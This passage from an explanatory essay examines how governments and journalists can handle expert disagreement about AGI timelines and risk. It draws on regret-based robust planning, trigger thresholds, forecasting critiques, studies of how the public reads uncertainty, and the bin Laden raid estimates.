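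The analysts then tested four sets of measures that added projects when reservoirs and river flows were low. Saving water in cities and on farms helped in most of the difficult futures, while expensive projects such as desalination were worth building mainly in the driest. The states could therefore start with conservation and postpone the argument about desalination.

Analysts often compare options by regret, meaning how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future:

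regret = cost of the plan in that future − cost of the best plan for that future

A cautious decision-maker can choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret. This method doesn't require probabilities, which is attractive when experts can't agree on them, but it can lead to odd choices.

### How experts who disagree can support the same AI policy

Suppose AGI will come either early or late, and a government can choose among three policies. It can impose strict rules now, wait, or build capacity with triggers, which means hiring inspectors and drafting rules that take effect only if AI reaches a specified level of ability. The costs in this example are invented, and each includes both the cost of the policy and the harm it fails to prevent.

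| Policy | Cost if AGI comes early | Cost if it comes late | Largest regret | Expected cost at a 20% chance of early AGI | Expected cost at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Capacity with triggers | 40 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 28 |

Capacity with triggers has the lowest expected cost both for an expert who gives early AGI a 20% chance and for one who gives it 60%. Strict rules would still cost less if AGI came early, and waiting would cost less if it came late.

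If p is the probability that AGI comes early, the expected cost is 30 for strict rules, 100p for waiting, and 10 + 30p for capacity. Capacity is cheaper than waiting if

10 + 30p < 100p, or p > 1/7

and cheaper than strict rules if

10 + 30p < 30, or p < 2/3

Everyone who puts the probability between about 14% and 67% can support the same policy. The government can choose that policy without knowing who is right, as long as it knows the answer is probably in that range.

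This agreement depends on the costs. If capacity costs 5 more in both futures, its expected cost rises to 21 for the expert who gives early AGI a 20% chance, who would then prefer waiting, at 20. It rises to 33 for the expert who gives early AGI a 60% chance, who would then prefer strict rules, at 30. The 60% expert stops preferring capacity if its cost rises by more than 2, and the 20% expert does so if it rises by more than 4. Capacity may still be a reasonable compromise with an increase of 5, since its expected cost is only 1 above that of the 20% expert's favourite and 3 above that of the 60% expert's.

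If capacity costs 15 more (55 if AGI comes early, 25 if it comes late), it never has the lowest expected cost, however likely early AGI is. A government that minimised its maximum regret would still choose it, because its largest regret is 25, compared with 30 for strict rules. This is a good reason to use regret to find weaknesses in a plan, but not as the only basis for a decision.

### RAND's advice on triggers

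RAND has mainly offered these ideas as general advice when writing about AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios and preparing for a range of futures. They do not test competing policies in thousands of simulated futures, as RAND's analysts did for the Colorado River.

They divide policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, a government benefits from technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international cooperation. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if it comes soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it comes late. Officials who choose a policy that depends on timing should state their assumption and revisit it as evidence comes in. A flexible EU budget would be among the policies that do not depend on a date.

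Sarma and colleagues also say what kind of evidence should prompt each policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to job losses and wages, but governments have to build the systems to deliver it years in advance. Support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts. This last recommendation is less neutral than it sounds, because a ten-year research programme may be of little use if AGI arrives in three years, and people who fear that AI is advancing too fast would not count faster progress as a success in every future.

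Some people argue that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be so harmful, while preparing too soon would only waste some money. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously, especially on security, but point out that premature rules can protect large companies from competition and discourage research, a loss nobody will be able to measure. The argument could also justify almost any spending on safety if taken far enough.

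They suggest two triggers for rethinking plans that assume late AGI: AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI companies are in the best position to measure automation of their own research, but competition and fear of regulation give them reasons not to share the results. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed does not show whether AI has passed the 50% mark, because a laboratory's speed is different from the share of its work that AI does.

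Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to stay hard for years, and no single result changed policy much. People struggle to choose the right threshold in advance and argue about what it means once AI crosses it. The Thames plan has no automatic responses either, but it does have fixed reviews and a deadline for choosing a barrier. A government that adopted RAND's triggers without similar reviews and deadlines could easily discuss each new result and do nothing.

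AI triggers also need to come much earlier than they might seem to. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every d months, and a response takes m months, the rule for the Thames becomes

trigger length = critical length / 2^(m/d)

Suppose a government wants rules in force by the time AI can complete a four-week project, or 160 hours of work, and needs two years to pass them. If task length doubles every 4.6 months, as in the United Nations panel's chart, it grows about 37-fold in two years. The government would then have to start work on the rules when AI can complete tasks of a little over four hours. METR's figure was already about 12 hours in February 2026. If task length doubles every seven months instead, the government would have to start at about 15 hours. At either rate, a government that waited until AI could complete the four-week project would be two years late, unless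 it had already passed the rules and left only the start date open.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should stop taking sides between short and long forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI. He means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median forecast is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

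One of Ord's reasons is the disagreement itself. Someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. The other is that individual forecasters' own distributions are already wide. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top human experts implied a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely of these, would be planning for an outcome with a 35% chance.

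Ord expects ministers to make two mistakes when a forecast covers a wide range of dates. Some will pick whichever date suits them, since the experts consider it credible. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait for the uncertainty to clear, but it may not clear until AI is already transforming the world and only crude responses are left.

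Ord recommends that governments hedge against early AI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because they are least prepared for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus on it too much. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord saw about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so writing one would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. New research fields and organisations can also be worth starting, even though they may take longer to pay off. If AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead, China may have caught up in chips, and voters may be far more hostile to AI, so plans that depend on today's politics could fail.

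Ord is right that a single date is a poor basis for planning, but his argument for a wide forecast is less certain. Widespread disagreement among forecasters is a reason for doubt only to the extent that they are about equally likely to be right, and new evidence can make some more likely to be right than others. For example, the AI 2027 team changed its forecasts because of METR's report of November 2026, which came out after Ord's numbers, and someone with a broad forecast should take that report into account too.

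The width of a forecast also matters less to some decisions than to others. In the example with three policies, the government needs only the probability that AGI comes early. Ord's one in five would favour building capacity whether the remaining 80% covered ten years or a thousand. For the book, too, it matters only whether AI comes within five years. The rest of the distribution matters when planners decide how much to invest in projects that take 5, 10 or 20 years.

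### Policy without extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they ask how a forecaster could justify such a figure to a sceptic. An insurer can point to thousands of past accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. Astronomers can combine observations of small asteroids with physics to estimate the risk from large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at less than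 a hundredth of that.

A forecaster's good record on other questions does not do much to show that their forecasts of rare events are accurate, because scoring rules barely penalise exaggerating those probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that they never go below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. With the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, it would take about a hundred million. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only about 1% of questions, and then by very little. If the second forecaster never goes below ε, the number of forecasts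 needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score.

They also object on political grounds. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and reasonable people can reject one that rests on a guess about extinction. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They accept forecasts of milestones such as test results and economic effects, for which forecasters can build a relevant track record.

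This is a strong argument against using a precise extinction probability in a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose that waiting in the invented example costs 1,000 instead of 100 if AGI comes early, because the harm could be catastrophic. Capacity is then cheaper than waiting whenever the chance of early AGI is above about 1%, rather than above 14%. If the uncertain event were a catastrophe, the government would have to decide whether its chance was above or below 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that track records can't settle this.

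Unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that anyone who accepts this uncertainty can't also be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader asked for policies that would also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor do give reasons why forecasters might exaggerate, such as the tendency of worried people to take up AI forecasting. They also argue that those who want to restrict freedom should bear the burden of proof. That political principle is defensible, but it concerns who should bear the consequences of a mistake and doesn't establish how large the risk is.

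Their test is also stricter than it looks. In the example, capacity with triggers costs 10 more than waiting if AGI comes late. If late AGI stands for a world where the risk is negligible, capacity fails the test, even though it has the smallest maximum regret and both experts support it. It would pass only if the inspectors also did enough good in other ways, such as finding security flaws in ordinary software. A government that insists on a benefit even when the risk is negligible would have to reject nearly all insurance, because insurance costs money when nothing goes wrong.

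### Hidden probabilities and missing hedges

Robust planning still involves probabilities, because someone has to choose which futures to test. Of the 1,959 river-flow sequences in the Colorado study, only 112 (6%) came from climate models. Most relied at least partly on tree rings, which record wet and dry years over many centuries. An analyst who reported that a plan worked in 90% of these futures would therefore be saying very little about climate change, though the number would look like a probability of success. Analysts can avoid this mistake by reporting the conditions in which a plan fails, provided they have tested those conditions.

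Whether a plan passes also depends on how wide a range of futures it is tested against. When the Thames scientists cut their extreme case from 4.2 metres to 2.7, they removed futures that only the most drastic defences could have handled. They had good evidence, but the cut was still a judgement about likelihood. The OECD included a stall in AI progress and the British government left it out, so the same retraining policy could pass one test and fail the other. If planners said openly that they gave a future less than a 1% chance, critics could at least dispute the estimate.

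There may also be no policy that everyone can support. Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of their recommended preparations would not be ready in time. A government could then pay for inspectors and still suffer most of the harm. In the example, raising the cost of building capacity when AGI comes early from 40 to 44 is enough to make the expert who said 60% prefer strict rules. If that cost is above about 77, building capacity isn't the cheapest policy at any probability. The government would then have to choose between strict rules and waiting, and waiting is cheaper only if the chance of early AGI is below 30%. The experts who said 20% and 60% would favour different policies, and officials would have to decide which of them to believe.

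## What the cases share, where they differ, and how readers respond

Officials who have to decide which experts to believe, like voters, usually read a summary instead of the forecasts themselves. In the nine cases, some summaries were headlines, and others took a panel of scientists several years to produce.

| Case | Who summarised | What they did with the disagreement | What was lost | Could outcomes check it soon? | What decision followed |
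|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | AI Impacts, then news editors | Pooled the answers; editors picked one figure | The spread, and the later date of 2116 | No | None directly |
| AI 2027 | Newspapers | Compared one author's old date with another's new one | The medians, and the real size of the change | Not for AGI | None directly |
| "Human reasoning" in 2026 | The European Commission president | Selected company leaders' forecasts | Later dates and all probabilities | Yes, but the claim was too vague to score | A proposal for a more flexible budget, which needed no date |
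| Millennium Prize problems | The Forecasting Research Institute | Published the median and quartiles | Whether low forecasters doubted AI or the prize rules | Yes, within about a year | None directly |
| Earthquakes at nuclear plants | Two rival studies, later SSHAC panels | Averaged the experts, later had evaluators weigh the models | At first, how far bad questions had caused the gap | No | Official hazard figures and safety upgrades |
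| Covid-19 | Government advisers, ministers and the Forecast Hub | Combined models; ministers also showed a worst case | Conflicts between kinds of data; the worst case's assumptions | Within weeks for deaths, never for R | England's second lockdown |
| Climate | The IPCC | Gave a range for the climate's response and scenarios for emissions | How likely each emissions scenario was | No | Climate policies over several decades |
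| International AI Safety Report | Bengio's writers, the OECD and British officials | Wrote scenarios without probabilities | Which scenarios the experts expected | Partly, since AI soon overtook the slowest one | None that officials have named |
| Thames flood defences | The Environment Agency | Wrote a plan for many sea levels | How likely the extreme cases were | Partly, through regular reviews | Earlier deadlines for raising walls and choosing a new barrier |

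These cases are not a random sample, and several are here because something went wrong. They can't show how often each mistake happens.

In most of these cases, the forecasters had supplied the information that was missing from public accounts. AI Impacts printed both of its dates in the same paper, and Britain's modellers described their Covid scenarios in milder terms than the curve the public argued about. Most of the damage occurred when someone shortened a careful document for a larger audience.

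Summaries tended to be better when a particular decision depended on them. Engineers who have to build a wall need to know how high the water might rise, whereas an editor can print a forecast year such as 2047 without facing consequences. The White House was an exception, preferring a curve made in Excel to better forecasts when it was deciding when to reopen the economy.

### Speeches, procedures and the chance to be wrong

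Von der Leyen reduced a wide range of forecasts to one date in a single sentence, and no rule required her to name its source. An earthquake panel, by contrast, has to satisfy independent reviewers and then a regulator. This review makes errors easier to find, but it is slow, as it was in Switzerland. That is a problem for a summary of AI forecasts, which can go out of date in a few months.

Covid forecasters soon found out when they were wrong, so the Forecast Hub could improve its method within weeks. Forecasters of a single event such as AGI can't improve their methods this way. The Thames planners are in between, since they can't yet check a projection for 2100 but can measure whether the sea is rising as fast as they expected.

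Test results are the closest equivalent AI forecasters have to tide gauge readings, but they may not show which forecaster to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. These groups differed by up to nine years about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, but their forecasts for 2026 were so close that the result could hardly show which group was more reliable.

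### Whether a range costs trust

Officials and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another group also saw a minimum and a maximum, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat.

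The researchers then combined their four online experiments. They measured each effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

| What readers saw besides the estimate | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
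| A statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain (d = 0.19), but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians was not measurably lower.

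However, leaving out the central estimate may reduce readers' trust. In one experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Adding the range lowered trust in the number by only 0.1 points, while showing the range alone lowered trust by about half a point. This is a reason to print a median next to a range, though that isn't possible for the scenarios in the International AI Safety Report.

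However, readers found a figure about equally uncertain whether the range they saw was half or twice as wide as the real one. They noticed that there was a range but didn't take in how wide it was. If readers of AI forecasts do the same, "2035 to 2045" and "2030 to 2070" will leave much the same impression unless the journalist explains what the width means.

All five experiments concerned facts about the past or present, and each figure came from a single source. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people treat uncertainty about the future differently. Their results make it less likely that an official would lose much trust by giving an honest range of AGI dates, but the experiments did not test forecasts or ranges that result from experts disagreeing.

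### Experts who conflict and experts who agree on a range

Two experts might both say that the chance of an event is somewhere between 25% and 75%, or one might say 25% and the other 75%. The average is 50% in both cases, but people tend to react to them differently.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reported three studies in which people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed over two precise sources that conflicted, and considered the conflicting sources less credible. The preference depended on what was at stake, and people were almost evenly split when the outcome was bad.

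Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people who worked for American insurers, most of them actuaries, to set a price for covering houses against floods, hurricanes or fires that would cause $100,000 of damage. Two risk-modelling firms supplied the probability. They agreed on either 1% or a range of 0.5% to 2%, or they disagreed, with one saying 0.5% and the other 2%.

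For a one-year contract, the insurers charged on average 25% more when the firms agreed on a range than when the firms agreed on 1%, and 30% more when the firms disagreed. Disagreement therefore added only about 4.5% to the price under an agreed range, which could easily be chance. For fires, prices were 8% lower when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range. An earlier study of French actuaries found that disagreement raised prices, so the evidence is mixed.

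Much of the 25% may come from averaging the two figures rather than from a dislike of uncertainty. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which raises the expected loss from $1,000 to $1,250, so an insurer who used the average would charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they used an expected loss of $1,125, which covers only half the increase. Median prices rose by more than 25%, between 50% and 92.5%, so many insurers probably did add something for the uncertainty.

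The insurers' explanations differed more clearly than their prices. When the firms agreed on an estimate of 1% for fires, 58% of insurers thought both had done their work very well, but only 20% thought so when the firms disagreed. Insurers who saw an agreed range were more likely to say the task was difficult. For floods and hurricanes, which are harder to predict, disagreement harmed the firms' reputation much less.

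Readers may conclude that some of the experts are incompetent if told that AI experts "disagree", but that the question is hard if told that they "are unsure". An official might therefore be tempted to report the disagreement as a range, which would hide any split into two camps. It would be better to report both camps and explain why the question is hard.

Readers may also mind conflict less than the early studies suggest. In the experiment described in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people choosing between a conflicting and a vague version of the same gamble overwhelmingly picked the vague one. When they chose between one version and a small certain payment, it made no difference whether the gamble was conflicting or vague. A newspaper reader usually sees only one version of a story, which is closer to the second situation.

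### When two experts say "likely"

A reader who sees several forecasts also has to combine them. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, tested how people do this in eight studies with 7,334 participants. People usually average numbers, so two forecasts of 60% leave them at about 60%. When the forecasts are in words, people are more likely to reach a more extreme conclusion than any adviser gave. For example, some people who hear "likely" from two advisers conclude "very likely".

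In one study, two fictional advisers both thought it "rather likely" that a share price would rise, which was a 7 on a ten-point scale. According to the business school Chicago Booth, more than 29% of participants who saw the advisers' forecasts in words chose 8, 9 or 10. Only about 10% of those who saw numbers went beyond the advisers. The effect is large, but most people who saw words still didn't go beyond the advisers. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) explains that two advisers who say "rather unlikely" can also push an estimate down.

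Giving a more extreme estimate than either adviser is sensible if each has separate evidence, which is also the justification for extremising a panel's forecast. Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people take this into account. In their first study, 241 people estimated a tennis pair's chance of winning after hearing from two scouts. Either each scout had watched a different player, or both had watched both players. People gave more extreme estimates when the scouts had separate evidence, as they should, but they also gave more extreme estimates when the scouts used words instead of numbers.

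The tennis scenario made it unusually obvious who had seen which information. But someone who reads three articles in which experts call AGI before 2035 "likely" can't easily tell that all three rely on the same METR chart, and could end up more confident than any of the experts. Journalists can reduce this problem by printing each expert's probability, which also avoids the misreadings of likelihood words that Budescu found.

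### What happens when people read AI dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in an AI forecast changes readers' opinions. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes their experiment with 2,440 American adults. A control group saw no date, and each of the others read that experts expected job losses from "transformative AI" in one of three years (2026, 2030 or 2060).

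Earlier dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs, and they did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had seen a date, people in them were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy were not measurably different.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. This does not show that the 2060 date worried people more than the 2026 date did, since one effect can be statistically significant when another narrowly misses the threshold. The press release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the study's abstract. Its readers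 could therefore come away believing the opposite of the study's main finding.

The survey dates from March 2024, and people might react differently after the events of 2026. It also gave each person one date from unnamed experts, so it can't show how readers respond to experts who disagree. But it weakens one excuse for choosing an early date, because a politician who cites "2026" to win support for retraining programmes may mislead people without gaining that support.

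Arguments may affect people more than forecast dates do. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60% of the people who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk after a discussion at Harvard, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, the only changes were downward. Both groups were tiny. The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the newcomers, which is what nine people moving in the same direction would produce. The audience had also chosen to come, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

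### Equal space for two sides

Journalists often handle disagreement by quoting one expert from each side. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined the results in *Balance as Bias*, a 2004 study of 636 articles about global warming. The articles appeared between 1988 and 2002 in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal.

About 53% of the newspaper articles in the study gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural changes explain all of it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. About 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and another 6% presented only the human contribution. By the later years of the period, the IPCC had concluded that people were warming the climate, so equal space gave readers a false picture of what scientists thought. The study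 measured what newspapers printed, not what readers came to believe.

The psychologist Derek Koehler later tested readers' beliefs directly. He told everyone how many experts on a panel supported each side of a question, and also showed some people a comment from one expert on each side. Those people perceived less agreement among the experts, even though they had the full count. Printing the numbers is therefore necessary, but it may not undo the effect of two opposing quotations.

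Giving two sides equal space informs readers when experts are divided about equally. On AI Impacts' general question about extinction, nearly half of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, so an article could fairly quote one researcher who gave at least 10% and one who gave less. It would mislead readers if it quoted someone certain of extinction and someone certain of survival, because most researchers are in between.

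A small minority deserves less space, but being small is weaker evidence that it is wrong when the question is a forecast. Climate scientists had measurements that supported the majority view of what was causing the warming, but nobody can measure when AGI will arrive. On the Millennium problems, a quarter of LEAP's experts were closer to the truth than the median. An article can give such a group's reasons in full, as long as it also says that three-quarters of the panel disagreed.

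Counterarguments can also have a strong effect on readers. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll about arguments that AI is dangerous, and one reader commented that adding counterarguments had reversed the effect. This is one reader's interpretation, but it is a reason to test a "balanced" article on people before assuming it leaves them neutral.

### The bin Laden raid

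In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to attack a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the estimates he heard of the chance that bin Laden was there. The CIA officer who led the search said 95%, a deputy director said 60%, and most people seemed to put it at about 80%. A "red team", whose job was to question the evidence, said 40% or perhaps 30%.

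Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and reportedly concluded that the odds were fifty-fifty. A week after the raid, he said on television that "this was still a 55-45 situation" (WUSF, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama should have combined the estimates. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, the median is 70%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 75%. If he had ignored the red team and the search leader because each had reasons to lean one way, the average of the other two estimates would have been 70%. Unlike the earthquake estimates, these give much the same answer under any reasonable rule, and that answer is well above 50%.

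They also argue that the spread makes no difference to a choice that has to be made immediately. If p is the probability that bin Laden is there, B is the benefit of a successful attack and C is the cost of attacking the wrong house, then

expected value of attacking = p × B − (1 − p) × C

If 40% and 80% are equally credible, calculating the expected value for each and averaging the two gives the same answer as using 60% from the start. A president who is certain that the probability is 60% should therefore make the same choice as one who can't decide between 40% and 80%.

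Obama ordered the attack when he considered the odds roughly even. If he meant that literally, his threshold for attacking was no higher than about 50%, so being told 69% would not have changed his decision. The higher figure could have mattered to a more cautious president who would attack only above 60%.

The spread can matter when deciding whether to wait, because it may indicate that new evidence could change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser want advisers to state separately how much the estimate could change, and they illustrate this with several situations that all start with a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound. In one, analysts have exhausted their sources, and in a month the estimate will be 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, there is a 15% chance of learning that bin Laden is definitely not there, a 35% chance of learning that he is, and a 50% chance of learning nothing.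 If the president will attack at anything above 55%, waiting is pointless in the first situation. In the second, waiting gives him a 15% chance of avoiding a disastrous mistake, which he has to weigh against the risk that bin Laden escapes.

They admit that they can't say how such information would have influenced Obama without knowing his preferences and beliefs. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, also disputes their reading of "fifty-fifty" as a statement about the odds, and argues that Obama was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know, so Kay may well be right. If so, Obama did not necessarily give the low estimates too much weight, but his advisers had still left him to make sense of their disagreement on his own.
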